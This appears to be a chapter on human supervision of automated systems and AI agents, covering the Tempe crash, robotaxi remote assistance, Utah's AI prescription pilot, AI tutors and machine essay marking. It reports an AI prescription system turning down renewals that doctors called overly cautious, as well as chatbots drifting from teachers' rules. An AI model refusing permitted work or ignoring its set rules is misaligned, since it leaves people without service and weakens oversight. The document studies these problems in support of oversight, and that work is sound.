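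Offices should be careful about copying how software engineers supervise agents. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. Engineers can also restore an earlier version of the code in seconds, but some office mistakes can't be undone this way. If a bookkeeper's agent sends an email wrongly accusing a customer of not paying, restoring the ledger doesn't retract the email.

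## Driverless cars and medical software

Mistakes by driverless cars and medical software can injure people, so public bodies have investigated how people supervise these systems and published details that private firms usually keep secret. Driverless cars allow a comparison between supervisors who must notice faults themselves and those who wait for the car to alert them. Medical software shows how doctors might move from approving each decision to checking a sample afterwards.

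### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and its operator was on the loop, sitting behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's data and a video of the operator. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

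| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Hasn't detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies the pedestrian as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other" and plans to steer round the object | Looking down |
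| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

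Uber had added the one-second delay so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. The company relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car gave her no signal when the delay began. The car needed 2.1 seconds of hard braking to stop, and its alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, so she could have prevented the crash only by seeing the pedestrian herself.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times.

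The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors.

Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. A new tablet made recording easier, but without the second person, no one else was there to spot hazards or notice the operator watching television.

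Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which don't measure whether she was watching the road.

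Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's own. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it may overstate how well the braking would have worked, but a second automatic safeguard would probably have protected her better than a supervisor who had stopped watching.

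The vigilance experiments give reason to expect such lapses, and the NTSB concluded from wider research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. They get worse as failures become rarer. Using the phone was a serious breach of the rules, but a company that relies on someone to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours should also check that she is watching.

When Uber resumed testing, it brought back the second operator and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. If an operator looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system alerted the operator and notified a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The NTSB said the second operator and the cameras had begun to address the problems with oversight.

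### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Waymo's robotaxis can carry passengers without anyone in the driver's seat. If a car can't resolve a situation, it can request advice from a remote assistant. Senator Ed Markey questioned Waymo and six other companies about this arrangement in February 2026. The Verge's *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* quotes Waymo's reply that its assistants "provide advice only when requested" by the driving system.

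Waymo's remote assistance workers can't steer its cars. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a team in the United States that responds to crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car. Waymo also says that assistants don't passively watch live video, that the car can reject their advice, and that it resolves most of its requests before anyone responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*.

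A driverless car's ordinary driving is out of the loop under the do-nothing test, because nobody who could stop the car is watching. A human assistant supervises the car live only while handling a request, and even then the car makes the final decision.

As of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants, including the incident team, were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant, although some of the cars will have been parked or charging.

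One person can look after so many cars because she isn't watching them. Waymo also reports over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. To stay below the 70% workload limit from the earlier experiments, an assistant could spend an average of up to 74 seconds on each ride. Whether 70 assistants are enough depends on how often the cars ask for help and how long each request takes, so we can learn little about safety from the ratio alone. Requests may also come in bursts. If a power cut put out a city's traffic lights, hundreds of cars might ask for help at once.

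The Office of Senator Markey argues that fully driverless cars need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than cars with a backup driver. Its investigation found that the companies set their own limits on communication delays. Waymo's typical one-way delay from abroad is about 250 milliseconds, according to the Particle News summary, and a car at 45 mph travels about five metres in that time. That delay would be a serious problem for someone steering remotely, but it matters much less if the car can wait safely for advice.

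Every company told Senator Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice from a remote assistant, but his office says a recent NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. If a car can follow bad advice, a remote assistant can cause accidents as well as prevent them, so the companies should test how their cars respond to wrong answers.

### Noticing a fault and answering a call

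The operator in Tempe and a remote assistant at Waymo have different jobs, although both supervise cars that drive themselves.

| | Operator in Tempe | Remote assistant at Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts her to act | Her own observation | A request from the car |
| When she has to pay attention | The whole trip | During a request |
| Cars per person | One | About 43 in the fleet |
| What she has to work out | Whether something is wrong | What the car should do about a problem it has flagged |
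| Main weakness | She stops watching | The car never asks, or she gives bad advice |

The assistant's job suits human attention better because each request gives her something specific to do. But she can't help with a danger that the car fails to recognise.

The Tempe car tracked the pedestrian for 4.4 seconds before it predicted a collision. If it had called a remote assistant at that point, the assistant would have had 1.2 seconds to understand the problem and respond. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, so even a perfect assistant would have been too late.

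A remote assistant can fix only the faults that the car reports. If a car asks for help with 80% of its serious faults and assistants resolve 95% of those in time, they resolve 76% of all its serious faults. Better training for the assistants could raise this to 80% at most. Raising it further would require the car to recognise more of its faults.

A company can add triggers that don't depend on the car predicting a crash. In Tempe, the car's classification of a nearby object kept changing, and a car could be set to slow down whenever this happens. This would cause some unnecessary slowing, so the company would have to test how often it happens. A separate braking system can also catch some of the main system's mistakes. To find the faults that neither system catches, staff need to audit rides in which the car never asked for help.

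The same limit applies to the invoice agent, which won't ask the bookkeeper about a customer it has confidently confused with another.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The system counts as an AI agent here because it can send a prescription to a pharmacy as well as recommend one. Patients can renew only drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The system can't change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

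The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, new illnesses and any tests she should have had. If it finds a conflict or a safety concern, it passes the case to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

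The amount of review is less clear than early coverage suggested. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could act alone in that class. But Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, requires this review for the first 250 patients overall:

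| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | In the loop |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Out of the loop, with a full audit |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Out of the loop, with an audit sample |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives another version, in which doctors check 10% of cases in phase two. The agreement lets the state change the terms in writing, so the plan may have changed since October. Patients can't tell from these accounts how closely a doctor will check their renewals in phase two, so the state should publish the current plan.

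### What 250 reviews would show

If reviewers found no faults in 250 renewals, they could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the fault rate was below 1.2%. If one renewal in 1,000 were faulty, they would have a 78% chance of finding no faults in 250.

Reviewing 250 renewals overall gives much weaker evidence about each drug class than reviewing 250 per class. The agreement's list of drugs covers at least nine classes, including blood thinners, heart drugs and antidepressants. If 250 renewals were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 28, and a clean record would show only that the class's fault rate was below about 10%. Blood thinners might get even fewer reviews because the list has far fewer of them than heart and blood-pressure drugs, although a mistake with a blood thinner can cause a stroke or serious bleeding.

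Phase three could also miss problems for a while. If there were 1,000 renewals a month and 1% were faulty, a random 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one faulty renewal, and a 10% sample would have a 63% chance. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but the review plan bases the move between phases on the number of patients and sets no minimum result. A minimum rate at which doctors agree with the system would be a better basis for reducing their role.

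### Results and objections

Fierce Healthcare reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. The first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

The 97% figure is generous because it counts every request where at least one of two doctors agreed with the system. In the other 3%, neither did. A doctor may disagree only to ask for more information and then find nothing wrong, so the 3% doesn't measure harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on a status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the reported disagreements posed at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" and that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

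These reviews have two weaknesses. The doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review. The doctors also judged each case on information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new kidney problem and the patient didn't mention it, the doctor might approve a drug that was no longer safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records, which would give reviewers a separate source of evidence.

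The system declined to renew the other 28% of requests and passed them to doctors, who thought 31% of these decisions were overly cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. This would save some patients a delay but could let through more renewals that a doctor should have seen. Like any new version, the adjusted system would need fresh reviews.

On 20 April, the state's medical licensing board urged Utah to suspend the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports. The board said it had learned about the pilot only after it began, and was concerned that the system would authorise renewals without enough clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed doctor approves every renewal in phase one. This addresses the concern about oversight in phase one, but in phase two prescriptions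 would reach the pharmacy before any doctor had reviewed them. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. The pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began.

The state also reported that outside testers had found the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. It said safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and blocked controlled substances. It didn't yet have strong evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

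Responsibility for mistakes is unsettled too. A doctor's name can appear on a prescription renewal she never reviewed, and the agreement protects her from certain disciplinary action if she only lent her name. Injured patients can still sue, but the courts haven't decided whether the company takes on a prescribing doctor's usual responsibility, according to Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor quoted in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

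### A diagnosis without a clinician's reading

One diagnostic system has worked for much longer without a clinician reading its results. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software returns an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test her again in a year.

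Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the main trial that year. They analysed data from 819 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of an independent centre that reads retinal images. The software correctly identified 87.2% of people with more than mild disease and 90.7% of those without it. It gave a result for about 96% of patients.

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. At those rates, it would refer 87 of the 100, miss the other 13, and unnecessarily refer about 84 people. Specialists would find the unnecessary referrals, but the 13 missed patients would go home reassured. Nobody calls a clinician about them, just as nobody calls a remote assistant about a danger the car hasn't recognised. The yearly retest gives the clinic another chance to find the disease, which often develops slowly enough for this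 to help.

The system was still on the market in 2025 under the name LumineticsCore, and American clinics have had a billing code for this kind of automated test since 2021. LumineticsCore reports a result and takes no further action, so it isn't an AI agent. But it shows that a regulator may accept software working alone if the task is narrow and a trial has measured both false positives and false negatives.

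### What carries over to agents on a computer

These systems have much narrower jobs than most office agents. Uber's test cars drove themselves only on routes the company had mapped, Doctronic's list has 191 drugs, and IDx-DR looks for one disease. An office agent with a browser and an email account may meet a new kind of task every day, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on the next.

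Doctors and engineers also know many of the hazards in advance, such as drug interactions and pedestrians crossing between junctions. This knowledge helps only if designers act on it. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks but didn't design the car to account for them. An office can list the mistakes its staff already make, such as paying an invoice twice, and test the agent on all of them, but it will find it harder to list what an attacker might try.

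A robotaxi can often stop and wait for advice, and Doctronic's system can pass a patient to a doctor. However, a stopped car may block a road, and a delayed prescription renewal may leave someone without medicine. An office agent can usually pause with less risk, but the organisation should decide in advance where the agent can safely stop, and make sure it asks for help before passing that point.

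Outside scrutiny is the hardest safeguard to carry over to AI agents in teaching and work. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash second by second and publish Uber's failings, and Utah's medical board could challenge the state in public. If an agent sends wrong invoices, the firm may be the only one to investigate, and it may prefer not to look too closely. It can still get some outside scrutiny by having someone from outside the team examine serious mistakes. A public authority isn't enough by itself. Arizona had one responsible for its roads, but didn't require Uber to apply for permission before testing there.

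## Supervising AI agents in teaching

The European Commission's research centre applied the three supervision structures to teachers in *Emerging technologies and the teaching profession* (Vuorikari, Punie and Cabrera Giraldez, 2020). Inria's *Teacher in the Loop* (2022), a resource for training teachers, gives the model's example of each:

- With the teacher in the loop, software that marks a high-stakes exam or diagnoses a learning disability only recommends a decision. The teacher gets enough information to review it, and nothing happens until she decides.
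- With the teacher "over" the loop, a learning platform recommends an activity to a pupil and the teacher keeps an overview.
- With the teacher out of the loop, a pupil uses an educational app outside school, where harm is unlikely and would be minor.

Under the do-nothing test, a teacher who is "over" the loop is on the loop if she can change the activity in time, and out of the loop if she finds out on Friday what the platform assigned on Monday.

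The model sorts decisions by how much harm one mistake could do. This works for exams, where a pupil can lose a place on a course because of one wrong mark. It works less well for recommended activities, where one exercise that is too easy does no damage but a term of them can leave a pupil months behind.

### Levels of automation and levels of teaming

Inge Molenaar, a Dutch education researcher, adapted the car industry's six levels of driving automation to classrooms. In the OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021), she describes who has control and who monitors at each level.

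| Level | What the technology does | What the teacher does | Nearest structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Teacher only | Organises nothing | Everything | No agent to supervise |
| 1. Teacher assistance | Supplies materials and information about pupils | Makes every decision | No agent to supervise |
| 2. Partial automation | Handles specific tasks, such as choosing problems | Monitors all of it | On the loop |
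| 3. Conditional automation | Handles more tasks and calls the teacher at critical moments | Monitors, and takes over when called | On the loop, with alerts |
| 4. High automation | Runs the learning within one subject | Steps in only in exceptional cases | Out of the loop |
| 5. Full automation | Runs the learning in every subject | Nothing | Out of the loop |

The scale has no separate level for an agent that needs approval for each action. Level 3 has the same weakness as a robotaxi's requests for help, because both rely on the software to detect a problem. If a pupil clicks through hints until the answer is right, the software may record good progress and never alert the teacher. Molenaar says that full automation may never be appropriate in education.

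Cukurova, Suraworachet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, object that Molenaar's levels only divide tasks between teacher and machine. That suits organisations that want more output, but it leaves little room for how the work changes a teacher's own skill. Their five levels describe what the teacher and the AI exchange:

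1. Transactional: the teacher asks for a routine job, such as a translation, and the AI does it.
2. Situational: the AI reports on the class, and the teacher combines the report with what she has seen and decides what to do.
3. Operational: the teacher sets a goal or plan, and the AI carries it out.
4. Praxical: the teacher corrects the AI's work, and the AI adapts to her corrections.
5. Synergistic: the AI also challenges her corrections and gives its reasons, and both may change their approach.

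These levels don't determine the supervision structure, so a school has to decide separately who has the final say. At the operational level, for example, an agent could send each worksheet to the teacher for approval or straight to the pupils. At the synergistic level, an agent that argues back might help a teacher see her mistake, but it might also talk her out of a good correction.

Education writers often say "teacher in the loop" when the teacher is on the loop. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for an agent that works with pupils by itself. The agent pauses and calls the teacher if, for example, a pupil keeps repeating a mistake or gets too frustrated. She can also change its limits or override its plan during the session. The session normally continues if she does nothing, so she is on the loop, and she is in the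 loop only when the agent has paused and is waiting for her. The design is sensible, but a school that buys "teacher-in-the-loop" software should ask whether a message can reach a child before an adult has approved it.

### How teaching differs from other work

A bookkeeper can stop what she is doing when an agent needs attention, but a teacher is already supervising a class, often of 25 to 40 pupils (Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Trust Gap*). Education researchers call coordinating pupils, tasks and time "orchestration". Classroom technology can add to this work by giving teachers more to monitor and more decisions to make, according to research cited in *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Fan-out figures therefore overstate how many agents a teacher can handle, because they are based on a supervisor who is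 free between interventions.

The people affected are children, and a 12-year-old may believe a wrong explanation, whereas a customer would probably complain about a wrong invoice. Nagashima and colleagues point out that school pupils are still learning to judge their own thinking and to work out what others are thinking. Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Will It Teach as Intended?* that teachers are legally and professionally responsible for their pupils' learning and safety. Some uses of AI agents in teaching, such as evaluating what pupils have learned, are high-risk under EU law.

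Harm to learning is also slow and hard to see, so a teacher may have weeks to correct it but no sign that she needs to. *Launched*, an announcement by the British maths platform Eedi, summarises a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students with an unrestricted AI tutor improved while using it. On later tests without the tutor, they did significantly worse than students who had never had it. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have thought the tutor was working well.

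An invoice agent succeeds when the task is done, but a tutoring agent can help a pupil finish every exercise and teach him nothing, because the exercises were meant to make him do the work himself. Woollaston and colleagues therefore recommend agents that hold back answers and gradually withdraw their help. They warn that pupils also learn to game such systems, for example by typing a shallow answer to get past a reflection question. The only reliable way to find out what a pupil has learned is to give him a new problem to solve without the agent.

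### The LearnLM trial

The most detailed evidence on approving an AI tutor's messages comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025). The paper reports a seven-week trial in 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The tutor was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching.

One group of pupils saw a written hint when they got a maths question wrong on Eedi's platform. The other group had an online chat, which the software randomly assigned to a human tutor or to LearnLM. A tutor read each of LearnLM's messages and approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it, so the tutor was in the loop. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

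| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct on any later question on that topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

A pupil's second try at a question is a weak test of learning, because a pupil who has just talked the question through should get it right. Pupils did better with a human tutor than with a hint by 26 percentage points on the second try, but by less than 5 on the next topic.

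On the next topic, pupils did 5.5 points better after a chat with LearnLM than after one with a human tutor. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the true difference could be zero. The same pupils had both kinds of chat, so the trial can't show the effect of using only one kind for months. The researchers say that maths questions with precise answers suit AI unusually well, and that the results are little evidence about history or literature.

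Tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 draft messages unchanged. Their edits rarely corrected a fact. Of these edits, 44.3% adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM had drafted another question when the pupil had had enough. Another 19.5% changed the tone. One tutor liked to greet a pupil she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats. Software that flags only wrong answers would miss most of these edits.

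A later review found no harmful content and five factual errors, which the researchers report as 0.1% of all messages. But the review covered only the 926 messages that tutors had changed, so it couldn't have found wrong explanations that tutors had approved by mistake. Auditing a sample of the 2,691 approved messages would have shown how often this happened.

Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned from supervising LearnLM. One began asking pupils why they had chosen an answer, instead of trying to identify the misconception herself. This is the kind of benefit Cukurova and colleagues want, and it contrasts with the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

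Stanford's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* concludes from the trial that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". The trial can't support this, because pupils saw only messages that a tutor had approved, and tutors changed a quarter of the messages.

### What approval costs

After the trial, the researchers ran a small simulation in which six tutors worked while six others played pupils. A new chat began every minute until the tutor pressed a "help" button or did nothing for more than a minute. By then, tutors had an average of 2.3 chats open when they wrote their own messages and 3.5 when they checked LearnLM's.

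That apparent gain of about half is partly offset because chats with LearnLM took longer, at 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9. The researchers therefore estimate that a tutor could handle 41 chats an hour instead of 35, an increase of 16%, and that the cost per chat would fall from about £1.00 to £0.86. These figures are probably still optimistic for a whole day, since the researchers counted the open chats when the tutors were already at their limit.

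If all 30 pupils in a class needed help at once, approving every message would take nine tutors, so a class teacher couldn't do it alone. In the trial, a team of remote tutors approved the messages.

Eedi has since run a larger trial, with 1,525 pupils at ten schools. It compares four kinds of help: practice questions with recorded videos, human tutors, and two versions of an AI tutor, one of which also gets information about the pupil's past work. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the trial's registration, specifies an independent maths test as the main outcome and keeps each pupil in one group throughout, both improvements on the earlier trial. However, human tutors again check all of the AI tutor's messages, so neither trial can show what the checking adds. That would require a group whose AI tutor sends messages without approval. Eedi planned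 to share its results in summer 2026.

Other studies have had less encouraging results. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI tutoring was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies of AI tutors. One found tentative evidence that a little AI maths practice might help struggling middle-school pupils. In the other, an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and lowered their grades. The effect of an AI tutor seems to depend heavily on its design and its users, so a school's own product may not match the results of LearnLM with an expert checking every message.

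England plans to use such tools widely before this is settled. The Department for Education's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* says that up to eight companies will test AI tutors in schools "under teacher supervision", and that successful tools could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. "Under teacher supervision" could describe any of the three structures. Chantler-Hicks (2026) reports in *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* that it isn't clear how involved human teachers and tutors will be. The government's figure of five months' extra progress from tutoring comes from studies of human tutors.

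### When teachers write the instructions

A teacher who can't approve each message an AI agent sends can still write its instructions. Liu and colleagues studied this approach in ordinary lessons in spring 2025. Sixteen teachers in 39 classrooms wrote instructions for a chatbot, which then held 1,479 conversations with 878 pupils.

The conversations stayed fully on track 71% of the time, and fewer than 1% went badly off track. But 38% involved less demanding thinking than the teacher had planned, and the share rose to almost half when she had aimed for strategic reasoning. A teacher glancing at the screens would have seen pupils on task and might not have noticed that their thinking was less demanding than planned.

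Some instructions seemed to help. When teachers stated what a pupil had to do to finish, the shortfall was 0.22 levels smaller on the researchers' four-level difficulty scale. When teachers banned direct answers, the chatbot gave final answers 8.5 percentage points less often. The teachers chose their own instructions, so other differences between their classes may explain part of these results. The researchers measured the quality of the conversations, not what pupils learned.

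Riahi and colleagues tested how well chatbots follow such instructions. In summer 2026, 27 middle-school teachers in two US states spent about an hour setting up and testing their own chatbots. The chatbots' replies matched the intended persona 81.5% of the time, the teacher's rules 70.4% of the time and the teacher's purpose 59.3% of the time. Teachers ran these tests in a workshop, and pupils who want the answer would probably try harder to get the chatbots to break the rules.

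Before the lesson, a teacher should try to get the chatbot to break her rules, for instance by asking for the answer five times in different words. Software should enforce the important rules, as with payment limits. A chatbot can't copy out a solution that isn't in the material it receives, though it may still work the solution out.

*Beyond Prompt-to-App* (Kadir, Liow and colleagues, 2026) examined six attempts by educators to have an agent build a teaching app from a written description. Two drafts passed the automatic package and security checks, though it was still unclear whether they did what the educator had asked. The other four, all from one account, produced nothing usable, and the error messages used internal terms that didn't explain what to change. Six attempts are too few to show how common these problems are, but they do show that automatic checks may not assess an app's teaching,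 so a teacher has to use the app as a pupil would before she approves it.

### Controls and dashboards

Teachers and pupils don't always want the same controls. Nagashima and colleagues showed 16 pupils and 15 teachers in Germany storyboards of possible classroom AI and compared their reactions. The two groups disagreed about how far to trust AI, about the social and emotional side of learning with it, and about sharing data. Their preferences also depended on how well the teacher and pupils already got on without AI. Nagashima and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which pupils wanted to choose their own partners for group work, while teachers wanted more say because friends tend to chat.

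In *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 17 teachers and 13 students about software that suggests when students should work in pairs and with whom. They recommend that the teacher set the structure at the start and that students get more choice as the activity goes on. They also cite evidence that too many controls slow a teacher down during a lesson. A few controls that the teacher can use without reading, such as one that pauses every screen, are probably more useful than a page of settings.

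Nagashima and colleagues cite an experiment in which teachers who had live analytics from tutoring software supported their pupils' learning better. However, if a dashboard has a line for each of 30 pupils and each line takes two seconds to read, reading it all takes a minute. A teacher who does this every five minutes spends a fifth of the lesson on it. A dashboard that lists only the pupils who need help would take less time, but the teacher would then depend on the software to choose the right ones.

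### Machine marking

Under the research centre's model, a high-stakes exam should have a teacher in the loop. Some American states instead let software score most essays. According to ClassCloud, a company newsletter, software will score about 75% of essay responses in New Jersey's new tests.

In Massachusetts, a temporary technical fault in 2025 gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays (0.19%), according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state education department said the fault affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

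A teacher in Lowell noticed odd scores in mid-July, when districts had the preliminary results. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly* reports that one essay was off by one point, another was off by two, and a third had received zero out of seven when it deserved six. The state's contractor rescored the affected essays, rechecked random batches and resolved the problem by early August.

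*An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, by a critic of the scheme, says that people look at only 10% of the essays. If so, humans are out of the loop for the other 90%, and the 10% serve as an audit sample. A random 10% would have included about 140 of the faulty essays, yet it was a teacher who raised the alarm.

One possible reason is that markers often disagree anyway. Suppose human and machine scores normally differ by at least two points on 1% of essays. In a sample of 75,000, that gives 750 large disagreements, and the fault would have raised this to at most about 890. Someone who looked only at the overall rate could easily miss the increase. A targeted check would work better for the worst errors, such as having a person read every essay that has a full page of writing and a score of zero.

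The teachers could recognise a wrong score because they knew how their pupils wrote. Schools should therefore see the essays with the scores, and have time to challenge the scores before they count. The open letter also argues that the department has little to lose from a wrong score, while the state can take action against districts that score badly.

### One class of 30

Suppose a maths teacher sees a class of 30 pupils for three lessons a week. In each lesson, the pupils spend 20 minutes with an agent that picks exercises and gives hints. Other agents comment on homework, mark quizzes and tests, and write to parents. The times and rates in this example are invented.

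A teacher with 30 pupils can't approve every hint an AI tutor gives during a lesson. At eight messages per pupil, about the length of a chat in the LearnLM trial, 20 minutes of practice produces 240 messages. If each takes ten seconds to read, the teacher needs 40 minutes to check them all.

On the loop, she relies on alerts. If each pupil gets stuck once per hour of practice, she gets ten alerts a lesson. At a minute and a half each, they keep her busy for 15 of the 20 minutes. That is 75% of the time, above the 70% at which operators' performance fell in the military studies, and it leaves her little time to watch the room. So she sets these rules:

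- If a message suggests that a child is upset or unsafe, the agent pauses the chat and alerts her and the school's safeguarding lead at once.
- If a pupil repeats a mistake after two hints and makes no progress for five minutes, the agent alerts her.
- If five pupils make the same mistake, she gets one alert and can explain it to the whole class.
- If a pupil succeeds with hints but fails the next question without them, his name goes on a list for after the lesson.

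With these rules, she gets about four immediate alerts a lesson, which take six minutes. The remaining cases go on the list, grouped by type of mistake, and she spends four minutes on it afterwards. She should still watch for false alarms. If the pupils write 720 messages a week and the software wrongly flags 1% of them as distress, she gets about seven false alarms a week. That is more than half of her 12 immediate alerts a week, and she has to treat each one as real.

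| Action | Structure | Her part | Minutes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose exercises and give hints | On the loop | Immediate alerts (18) and the list (12) | 30 |
| Comment on homework | On the loop; comments wait overnight | Reads five at random and three that the software flags | 8 |
| Mark a weekly quiz taken without the agents | Out of the loop | Re-marks three at random | 6 |
| Propose marks for a test every six weeks | In the loop | Marks all 30 herself first, at four minutes each | 20 |
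| Remind parents about forms and dates | On the loop; messages wait an hour | Checks the text and the list of recipients | 3 |
| Write to a parent about one child | In the loop | Reads and approves six | 12 |
| Diagnose a learning disability, or tell a parent about a safeguarding concern | Not available to the agents | Refers the case to a specialist | As needed |
| No agent action | None | Compares quiz results with practice scores | 10 |
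| No agent action | None | Revises the instructions and tests them | 15 |

The total is 104 minutes, 18 of them during lessons. The agents can't write to parents about safeguarding because the parent may be the person putting the child at risk.

The ten minutes the teacher spends comparing practice and quiz scores matter most for learning. If a pupil gets 90% in practice and 40% in the quiz, he is probably relying on the AI agent's hints instead of working out the answers himself. She can then limit his hints or teach him the topic herself.

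If she did all the marking, commenting and writing to parents herself, it might take 210 minutes a week. The agents reduce her work outside lessons to 86 minutes, so she saves about two hours. They save her no time on the test, because she marks every paper before she sees the proposed mark. Her quiz audits are too small to justify dropping that safeguard. She checks three papers a week, or 36 in a 12-week term. If all 36 were marked correctly, the rule of three would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 8% of papers are marked wrongly.

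A secondary teacher may have five such classes, in which case supervising the agents would take her 8 hours 40 minutes a week. If her school doesn't allow for this in her timetable, it should expect her to skip the audits.

### Teaching students to manage agents

Students who go on to supervise agents at work will need to write briefs, spot faults and step in. It is still unclear how well courses in managing agents teach these skills, but some research on adults suggests what the courses should include.

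In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught more hidden faults after learning how well they had done on their first answers, and their programming skill mattered more than their experience with AI agents. A course on supervising agents should therefore tell students what they missed. It shouldn't replace lessons in the subject itself, because a student who can't solve an equation can't reliably check an agent's solution.

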